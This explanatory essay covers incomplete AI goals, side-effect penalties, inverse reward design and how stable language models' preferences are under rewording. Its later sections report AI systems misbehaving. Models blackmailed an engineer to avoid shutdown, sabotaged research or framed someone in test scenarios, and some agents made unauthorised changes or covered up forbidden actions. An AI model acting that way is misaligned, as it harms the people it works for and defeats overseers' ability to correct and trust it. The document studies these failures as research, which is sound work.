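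In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. The result would let researchers search for stochastic latents and still use the cleaner theorem about translation. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that one step was wrong. In that step, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the latent variable with a fresh random draw based on X₁ alone and claimed that this would not make the errors much larger.

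Later that month, Lorell proved a version of the step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. He replaced Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc had used, with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. By this measure, each new error is at most five times the sum of the old ones. He was not sure whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure. A new proof of the full result followed in August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob did not depend on any of this, but the new proof lets it apply in more cases, because finding a stochastic natural latent is now enough to show that a strict one exists.

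### The child's list again

We can sometimes use the theorem to choose between translations when the old utility function doesn't settle the choice. Suppose the child had two signs of whether she was on Father Christmas's list: the presents in her stocking and what her parents said about her behaviour the day before. She could work out whether she was on the list from either sign alone, and once she knew, neither sign gave her any more information about the other. Whether she was on the list was then a natural latent. Any model that makes the same predictions about presents and remarks, and explains why they go together, must contain something from which she can work out the old answer. In her new model, this might be whether her parents think she has been good.

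That rules out many translations, including one in which she only ever wanted presents, whatever her parents thought. But it does so by identifying what in her evidence the list stood for. If she wanted to please Father Christmas himself, she is in the same position as the person who wants ghosts to be happy, and the theorem does not determine whether pleasing her parents is an acceptable substitute.

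## Goals written over an incomplete description

The child's new model did not include the list her goal was about. An agent can also have a model that includes everything people care about but a goal that covers only part of it. Such an agent may know that a vase is in its way, but it scores the same whether or not the vase gets broken.

### Rewards and merged states

AI researchers often write goals as reward functions in a *Markov decision process*, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). It then moves to a new state s′ with a probability P(s′ | s, a) that depends only on the current state and action. A "state" here is the situation at one moment, whereas in Savage it is a complete account of how the world might be. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that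 maximizes its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less.

A modeller can merge states without losing anything if the grouping is a *bisimulation*. This means that any two states s and t in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- The rewards are equal: r(s, a) = r(t, a).
- For every group G, the total probability of moving into G is the same from s as from t. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) writes this total as P(G | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summing over the states s′ in G.

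*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a robot that has to wash the dirty dishes in a room. The robot can merge states that differ only in the wallpaper, but not states that differ in where the dishes are or how dirty they are. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), this idea of merging states builds on a 1960 condition for merging the states of a random process in which nobody acts.

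*Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that a slight change in rewards or probabilities can completely change how exact bisimulation groups states. Researchers therefore often measure how close two states are to being equivalent. The conditions for exact bisimulation are also stricter than necessary. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that a modeller can merge two states if each action leads to the same best achievable total reward from both, even when the rewards arrive at different times.

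### A robot that never charges

Suppose a delivery robot starts each step at its depot and can either make a delivery or charge its battery. Most deliveries fail when the battery is low.

| Battery | Deliver | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | reward 10, battery becomes low | reward 0, battery stays full |
| Low | reward 2 on average, battery stays low | reward 0, battery becomes full |

Unless later rewards count for much less than immediate ones, the best policy is to deliver when the battery is full and charge when it is low, which earns an average of 5 per step. Suppose the modeller ignores the battery and merges the two states into one, "at the depot". In this model, delivering has an average reward between 2 and 10, charging has a reward of 0, and both lead back to the depot. The best policy is then to deliver every time, so the robot runs its battery down and earns 2 per step from then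 on.

Merging states was harmless in the omelette problem with the right average, but no average works here. The only reason to charge is to raise the battery level, and the merged model doesn't include the battery level.

Whether a merge is harmless depends on the reward function. Suppose the dishwashing robot splashes greasy water on the wallpaper. If its reward depends only on the dishes, merging states that differ only in the wallpaper is still a bisimulation, but it would not be if the reward included everything the owner cares about. The delivery robot's mistake lowers its reward, so its designers can see that something is wrong, but the dishwashing robot still gets full reward after splashing the wallpaper.

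### What happens to the attributes left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving things out of a goal can be arbitrarily costly. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that people care about, and people's utility U increases with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
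- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot has a *proxy* goal that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.
- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

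Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. The starting values below are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
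|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, so designers who checked only the early results would think the proxy was working.

The loss is limited here because the attributes stop at zero. The second theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss, which is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if every proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level. Diminishing returns are typically enough to satisfy the condition. But if utility is a + b, and a + b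 can be at most 10, a robot that maximizes only a can convert all of b into a without any loss of utility.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes the resemblance to economists' models of an employer who cannot fully observe a worker and rewards measurable results. The theorem is stronger than the concern raised by those models, but it relies on strong assumptions: all the attributes compete for the same resources, and the robot never stops at "good enough". In the example, a system that stopped partway would have done a lot of good.

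### Remedies that provably help

The simplest remedy is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes as they are. If the proxy also assigns the correct value to the included attributes when the omitted ones are held at those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But the robot then has to avoid changing attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

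Another remedy is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone intervenes. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is then to switch the robot off at once. "Consequences of Misaligned AI" therefore assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy requires.

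The person should then include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute divided by the extra resources that increase uses. In the example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for ad revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so the designers chose the right two attributes at first but were wrong to keep them. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. In general, an efficient robot that doesn't move too fast for its overseer keeps increasing the person's utility until the included attributes no longer have higher sensitivities than the rest.

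If the remedies are combined, so that the robot holds the omitted attributes fixed and the person keeps choosing the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy, the world converges to the best possible state.

The person in these proofs can see the whole state and knows how much she cares about each attribute, but she cannot write all the attributes down at once. The proofs therefore support revising a goal that lists too few attributes, but they do not cover an attribute she has never thought of, such as the filmgoer's dramas.

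### Measuring side effects

Designers can penalise change in general instead of listing everything the agent should leave alone. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe the usual form as the specified reward minus λ · d. Here d measures how far the current state is from a *baseline*, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

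In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues wanted a penalty that would make a robot walk around a vase but still let it break eggs for an omelette. They found that a poor choice of baseline, the state against which side effects are measured, creates new problems. When the baseline was the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the robot had never acted, a robot earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a belt and then put the vase back to be broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

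Their measure of change is the average loss of reachability:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states on the list and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot.

The result depends on which features the description lists. Suppose a robot that can stand in either of two places breaks a vase it cannot mend. Before the break, it could have turned the vase to face any of nine directions, and now it can sweep the pieces into any of nine piles.

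| What the states record | States with vase whole | States with vase broken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | not recorded | not recorded | 0 |
| Position, whether the vase is broken | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The same, and the direction of a whole vase | 18 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The same, but the pile instead of the direction | 2 | 18 | 0.1 |

Laplace's rule has the same problem, because it also counts every listed state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from people. If splitting a state divides its weight among the new states, as with probabilities, the number of directions or piles no longer matters. But someone then has to decide how much weight to give the whole vase.

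In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalize an action for changing the agent's ability to earn other rewards, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in the most the agent could earn under each of several *auxiliary* reward functions, which can assign random numbers to states. As few as five of these functions were enough to discourage side effects in small grid worlds, since breaking or blocking things tends to interfere with many goals. However, if the states do not record the vase, no auxiliary reward can depend on it.

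*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a learned representation instead. A neural network compresses the agent's observations from random exploration into one number, which serves as the auxiliary reward. This reduced side effects in much larger environments with little loss of performance on the main task. The method worked well with one auxiliary reward and poorly with more than two, but the paper does not establish why.

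A more detailed model does not solve the problem, because any action changes the positions of countless atoms. *Low Impact Agency* (2023) concludes that a useful measure of impact has to depend on which changes people care about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes describing the world with a huge number of ordinary variables, perhaps billions, in the hope that an AI system could not do anything drastic without disturbing most of them. This is easier for designers than specifying a complete goal, because they only have to list the variables, not decide how much each one matters. But Lindner and colleagues warn that an advanced system may change its own representation to make better predictions, and the designers would then lose control over how finely it distinguishes states.

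Treating all change alike also causes mistakes. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a chemical plant's controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases more oxygen. Raising the penalty does not help, because the controller eventually shuts the plant down.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the size of the penalty easier to set. It extends Turner and colleagues' method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

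### Side effects in office tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether language-model agents cause side effects in ordinary work. It gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In one task, the user asked only for a reply to a client's complaint. Four models replied and also commented on a related internal ticket.

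The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful ones. Of the 252 successful runs with unauthorised changes, 192 came from 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question first. The scoring counts every run of these tasks as successful, whatever the agent does. On the other tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

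The overall rate also depends on which changes count. It falls from 15.2% to 13.3% if an agent may do anything to an item it had permission to change, and to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count. Three people judged 106 of the possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. The differences between models were more robust. Under the strictest rule, the rates ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, although all the models completed between 85% and 96% of the tasks.

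*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies the same problem in coding agents and calls it "harmful success". An agent may finish a harmless task but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls along the way, and the user may not check because the task looks done.

### Treating the goal as evidence

A designer can also build an agent that expects its goal to be incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She prefers dirt paths to grass and tests the robot only on those two surfaces, but it later encounters lava.

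Assume that Alice tends to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in her tests. If w is a set of weights that might represent what she really wants, its probability given the reward function she wrote is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. φ counts the features along the route that her reward function produces in the tests, and Z(w) adjusts for the other reward functions she could have written. There is no lava in the tests, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the formula gives no information about the weight on lava. The weight she gave grass is therefore evidence of how she values it, but leaving out lava is not evidence that she doesn't mind it.

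Suppose reward weights of −10, 0 and 10 on lava are equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross the lava as if it were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead plans for the worst of the plausible reward functions and goes around. For the same reason, it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

In a harder test, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still tended to avoid lava, because reward functions that penalised lava's unusual readings were as plausible as Alice's. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as target.

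The cautious robot's choice also depends on how Alice encodes the features. Suppose option 1 is better by 5 under one plausible reward function, and option 2 is better by 1 under another. If option 2 has a value of zero for every feature, it is worth 0 under both functions, while option 1 is worth 5 or −1, so the robot chooses option 2. If option 1 has the zeros instead, option 2 is worth −5 or 1, and the robot chooses option 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to measure rewards relative to a reference point, and using the average features from the tests as that point worked best.

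The true goal must also be among the candidates. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values would probably not capture what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this by allowing any set of candidate goals over which the robot can calculate probabilities. Krakovna and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which is that the method assumes the reward was right for the tests. If the robot broke a vase in a test because Alice forgot to mention vases, it would conclude that she didn't care about them.

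### Correcting the goal and asking first

Turner and colleagues think of writing a reward function as a repeated game, in which designers watch what the agent does and correct its goal. Corrections can account for vases the designers forgot, but only after someone notices the damage, and they cannot restore a broken vase. Turner and colleagues therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to pursue other goals. They penalise increases in that ability as well as decreases, since an agent that hid to avoid being switched off would otherwise incur no penalty.

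An agent can also ask before it acts. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large impact penalty as a signal to consult the designer. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a simple version of this, telling three models to stop and ask before making a change visible to outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, this reduced the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. This drop would be smaller in practice, because a real user could answer the agent's question, whereas the test ended when the agent asked one.

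### Giving reasons in ordinary language

Designers can also explain what they want, as Anthropic does for its general-access Claude models in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced the instructions it had published in 2023 partly because Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training data and to rank the model's responses.

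The reason for a rule can cover features that the rule's author never listed. Suppose an office forbids its assistant to email outsiders without approval. The assistant moves a meeting, and the calendar automatically notifies the outside guests. The rule doesn't cover this. If the office had explained that it wants to check anything outsiders will see, the assistant could work out that it should ask first. Inverse reward design would also make the assistant wary of anything absent from its tests, but the explanation lets it see that moving a meeting with no outside guests is fine.

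The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate how far a reason extends. The assistant has to judge which differences matter, as Broome's principle requires for outcomes. The 28 changes without a clear majority suggest that people would often disagree about this. The words also have to mean the same thing to the agent as they do to people. Anthropic expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training, which makes a shared meaning more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

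All 11 models in the office test had been told twice to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs they made changes without asking first. This suggests that an agent can have a goal that covers a case and still fail to recognise the case when it arises. It is only indirect evidence about the constitution, because the models had brief instructions in their prompts and no explanation of why asking matters.

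Anthropic has kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. A fixed rule makes sense there because the company can describe in advance what it wants to prevent, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic could not write such a rule for every email, meeting and ticket.

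## Whether language models' preferences survive redescription

Explaining a goal to a language model in ordinary words works only if the model responds to what the words describe. If describing the same act differently would change its choice, whoever writes the prompt partly decides what the model does. Since early 2025, researchers have tested this by rewording the options, changing the form of the question, comparing broad outcomes with their parts, and using situations unlike those in training.

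### Lives saved and lives lost

Rewording the disease problem can affect language models more than it affects people. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models this problem and three similar ones, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each problem, the safe option preserves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble preserves everything or nothing. The researchers worded each problem both as a gain and as a loss, and gave each model each version 30 times.

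In some runs, the models could first read up to two, three or four "information cards" on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. The table shows how often the models chose the safe option without cards, and how the gap between the two wordings changed when they could read cards.

| Model | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording | Gap without cards (points) | Gap with two cards | Gap with four cards |
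|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

For comparison, the gap in the original experiment with people was 50 points, and most later experiments have found a smaller one. The researchers also gave the problems and cards to 198 students. The gap was 19 points when students opened at most one card before deciding, and there was no clear gap when they opened more. But the students saw each topic in only one wording, always with the gains first, so the wording may not account for all 19 points.

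The cards usually narrowed the gap, but this may be because most of the information on them counted against the gamble, rather than because the models relied less on the wording. GPT-4.1 always chose the safe option under gain wording, so its gap could close only if it chose that option more often under loss wording. Its share of safe choices under loss wording rose from 38% to 96%, but cards that only made the gamble look worse would have had the same effect. This does not explain GPT-4o-mini, which chose the safe option less often under loss wording with four cards (34%) than with two (60%).

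All six models had to answer without reasoning first, and stronger models are now available. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues. Wording affected the conversational models in that comparison but not the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The large gaps may therefore be typical of answers given without reasoning rather than of language models in general.

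Wording can also change the advice a model gives. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of groups of matched questions. Most of these changes involved an uncertain answer rather than a direct reversal, but they exceeded the ordinary variation between repeated answers. Some could be reasonable, because a user who mentions the chance of dying may be revealing what worries her.

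Converting the probabilities to one standard form greatly reduced the effect. This makes the advice more consistent but does not show which of the original recommendations was better. A standard form that described only losses might lead to different advice from one that described only gains.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much more consistency when they asked models to compare a wide variety of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

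A model may give different answers to the same question, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best fitted some of a model's choices, then checked how well they predicted the rest.

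The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also made more decisive choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers checked contained a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to $10 and the $10 to the kayak. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets. The study compared models only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether people would be more or less consistent.

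The researchers also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini survived superficial changes to the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. However, the researchers did not describe the same outcome as a gain and then as a loss in any of these checks.

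A high correlation also allows many reversals between outcomes of similar value. Suppose the true utilities on the list have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts each utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities under two wordings then have a correlation of about 0.96. But if the true utilities of two outcomes differ by 0.1, the model ranks them differently under the two wordings about 46% of the time. A model can therefore consistently prefer receiving $10 to an asteroid hitting the Earth, while its choice between two programmes that each save 200 people on average depends on the wording.

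The order of the options often decided close choices. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models were expressing indifference in the only way the question allowed. Averaging the answers from both orders gives each outcome a 50% preference in such cases, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

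That is a good reason to average the orders, but an agent with no preference between two outcomes would also produce a 50% split. Researchers could distinguish this from indifference, where the model values both outcomes equally, by adding $10 to one of them. An indifferent model should then choose that outcome in both positions, but a model with no preference may not.

### Allowing the answer "no preference"

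Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices. To compare how the model values lives in different countries, they gave each country a curve, U(N) = a · ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. According to these curves, GPT-4o would give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers note that the model may deny preferring either population if asked directly.

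Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result arose because the questions forced GPT-4o to choose. They had it compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time, on two scales. The first had four answers, each favouring one of the two countries, and the second added "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the first scale, much as in the earlier study, but answered "No preference" for every pair on the second.

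This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a firm ranking of nationalities. It does not show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because the model may have learned to answer any sensitive question neutrally. A more informative test would offer a choice between saving five Americans and saving one Japanese person, with "No preference" still available. A model that valued lives equally should save the five, while one that followed the ten-to-one rate should save the one. If GPT-4o still answered "No preference", it would be avoiding the question.

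Khan and colleagues also gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such surveys to decide which culture a model resembles. But people's answers can also depend on a survey's format, and the comparison with differences between countries does not show whether models are more sensitive to format than people are.

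In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. The letters in each pair expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects, from 0.03 to 0.09 depending on the value. Asking for reasons before the rating had effects from 0.015 to 0.77, and changing the model's assigned role, for instance from hiring manager to career coach, had effects of up to 0.37.

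The larger effects are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because the changes that produced them do more than reword the question. A career coach may reasonably look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does, and a model that writes out its reasons may take into account something it would otherwise have left out. Changing the number of points on the scale is closer to a pure change of format.

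### Broad outcomes and their parts

There is much less evidence about how models respond when someone divides an outcome more finely. An agent that keeps its estimate of a broad outcome should value it at the probability-weighted average of its parts. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they stated the probabilities in the question, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". In the other, the model had to infer the probabilities, as with "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which covers a victory by any of several candidates.

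In both tests, the difference between the value of the whole and the average value of its parts was smaller for more capable models. When the models had to infer the probabilities, this difference had a correlation of −0.68 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The result for stated probabilities was not guaranteed. Decision theorists usually define utilities through gambles, as in the example of the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, which makes the value of a gamble match the average by construction. Here the utilities came from how often a model chose one outcome over another, so the values of gambles could have differed considerably from that average.

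The election example is harder to interpret because the right average depends on the probability the model gives each candidate. Suppose it values one candidate's victory at 2, another's at 6 and a victory by either at 5. These values are consistent if the model gives the second candidate a 75% chance of being the winner, given that one of the two wins. But any value between 2 and 6 is consistent with some probabilities, so a strict test requires measuring the model's probabilities separately.

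Candidates in an election are also a familiar way of dividing up the possibilities, whereas the filmgoer noticed a distinction she had overlooked, the difficulty of the dialogue. To test something similar, researchers could ask a model how much it values a broad outcome, mention a distinction the first question left out, and then ask how much it values the whole outcome and each of its parts. If the value of the whole changed, they could examine whether the new detail gave the model a good reason to revise it.

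### Situations unlike the training examples

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) investigated which kinds of training would prevent this. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

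The table gives their results for Claude Sonnet 4. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of these responses | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
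| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The examples of advising users were the least similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as the larger set of scenarios that resembled the tests, with about 1/28 as much text. They also led to the best overall result on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour.

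The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When preparing the examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so practising conversations about ethics did little good on its own.

Training directly on similar scenarios generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail tests would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

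In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its responses.

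In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model then treats the prompt as the start of a story and acts as it would expect an AI in a story to act. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Some apparent failures to cope with a new situation may therefore occur because the model doesn't recognise that a description applies to it.

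In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then generalise to different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. The alignment examples leave open several ways of extending the goal, much as a preference for thrillers over comedies leaves open how to rank dramas. Training on the documents favours one of those extensions.

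Training against specific problems can also carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, and they don't know how to measure every problem that might arise in a new situation.

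Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 partly support him, since thousands of examples of good behaviour barely helped unless they included good reasoning. But the experiments also show that some training generalises much better than he describes.

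Lindsey wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, by which time Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered only some of the ways a model could misbehave. A rate near zero in fictional blackmail scenarios is good evidence about how a model will act in similar dilemmas, but weaker evidence about how it will act as an agent that finds a security flaw during a long technical task.

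### Unstable goals, absent goals or a poor test

A model that gives inconsistent answers may have stable preferences that the questions measure badly, or different preferences in different contexts, or it may have no preferences and produce whatever answer suits the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues mostly favour the view that models have stable preferences, while Khan and colleagues think models largely construct their answers in response to the form of the question.

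Some of the questions certainly measure preferences poorly. "You receive a horse" does not specify whether there is anywhere to keep it, so a model might imagine a stable on one occasion and a flat on another. Its answers could then differ even if its preferences stayed the same, because the listed outcome is itself an uncertain prospect, like most outcomes in Savage's small worlds. If this is the main problem, describing outcomes more fully, allowing a neutral answer and averaging over both orders of the options should make the results of different methods agree.

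Agreement would not prove that the preferences belong to the model. Mazeika and colleagues also had a language model answer as various politicians. The utilities it expressed as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. Mostly random answers could not match as closely as the first pair did. So a model can express coherent preferences while playing a role, and those it expresses when a question says "you" might belong to another role.

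The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between reading a prompt and answering. The predictions were better for larger models. This is evidence that the models represent something like value, but information can be present in a network without affecting its choices. Researchers could test for an effect by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the choices change as expected. Lindsey considers methods for inspecting activations increasingly urgent, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

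If a model has different preferences in different contexts, its answers should be coherent within each context. Researchers could fit one utility function to the model's choices between outcomes worded as gains, and another to its choices between the same outcomes worded as losses. If each function predicted new choices well in its own wording but the two often disagreed, the model would be switching between coherent sets of preferences, as Pettigrew suggests people with quasi-cyclical preferences do. The worse behaviour under other names is some evidence that context matters in this way, but it does not show that the model's preferences under each name are coherent.

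Researchers could use the disease problem as a more direct test by varying the number of lives that the safe option saves. If saving 201 people for certain made a model choose the safe option under both wordings, the model would have been nearly indifferent between the original options. If it still chose the gamble under loss wording when the safe option saved 300, the effect of the wording would outweigh 100 additional lives. If the number made no difference, its answers would not reflect any value it places on lives.

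A model's actions are better evidence of its preferences than any of these answers. Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they were only saying what they would do. In the experiments with the constitution, models that gave better answers to open questions about their values also did better on the blackmail test. This suggests that stated values and behaviour can change together, though more training might improve both without either causing the other.
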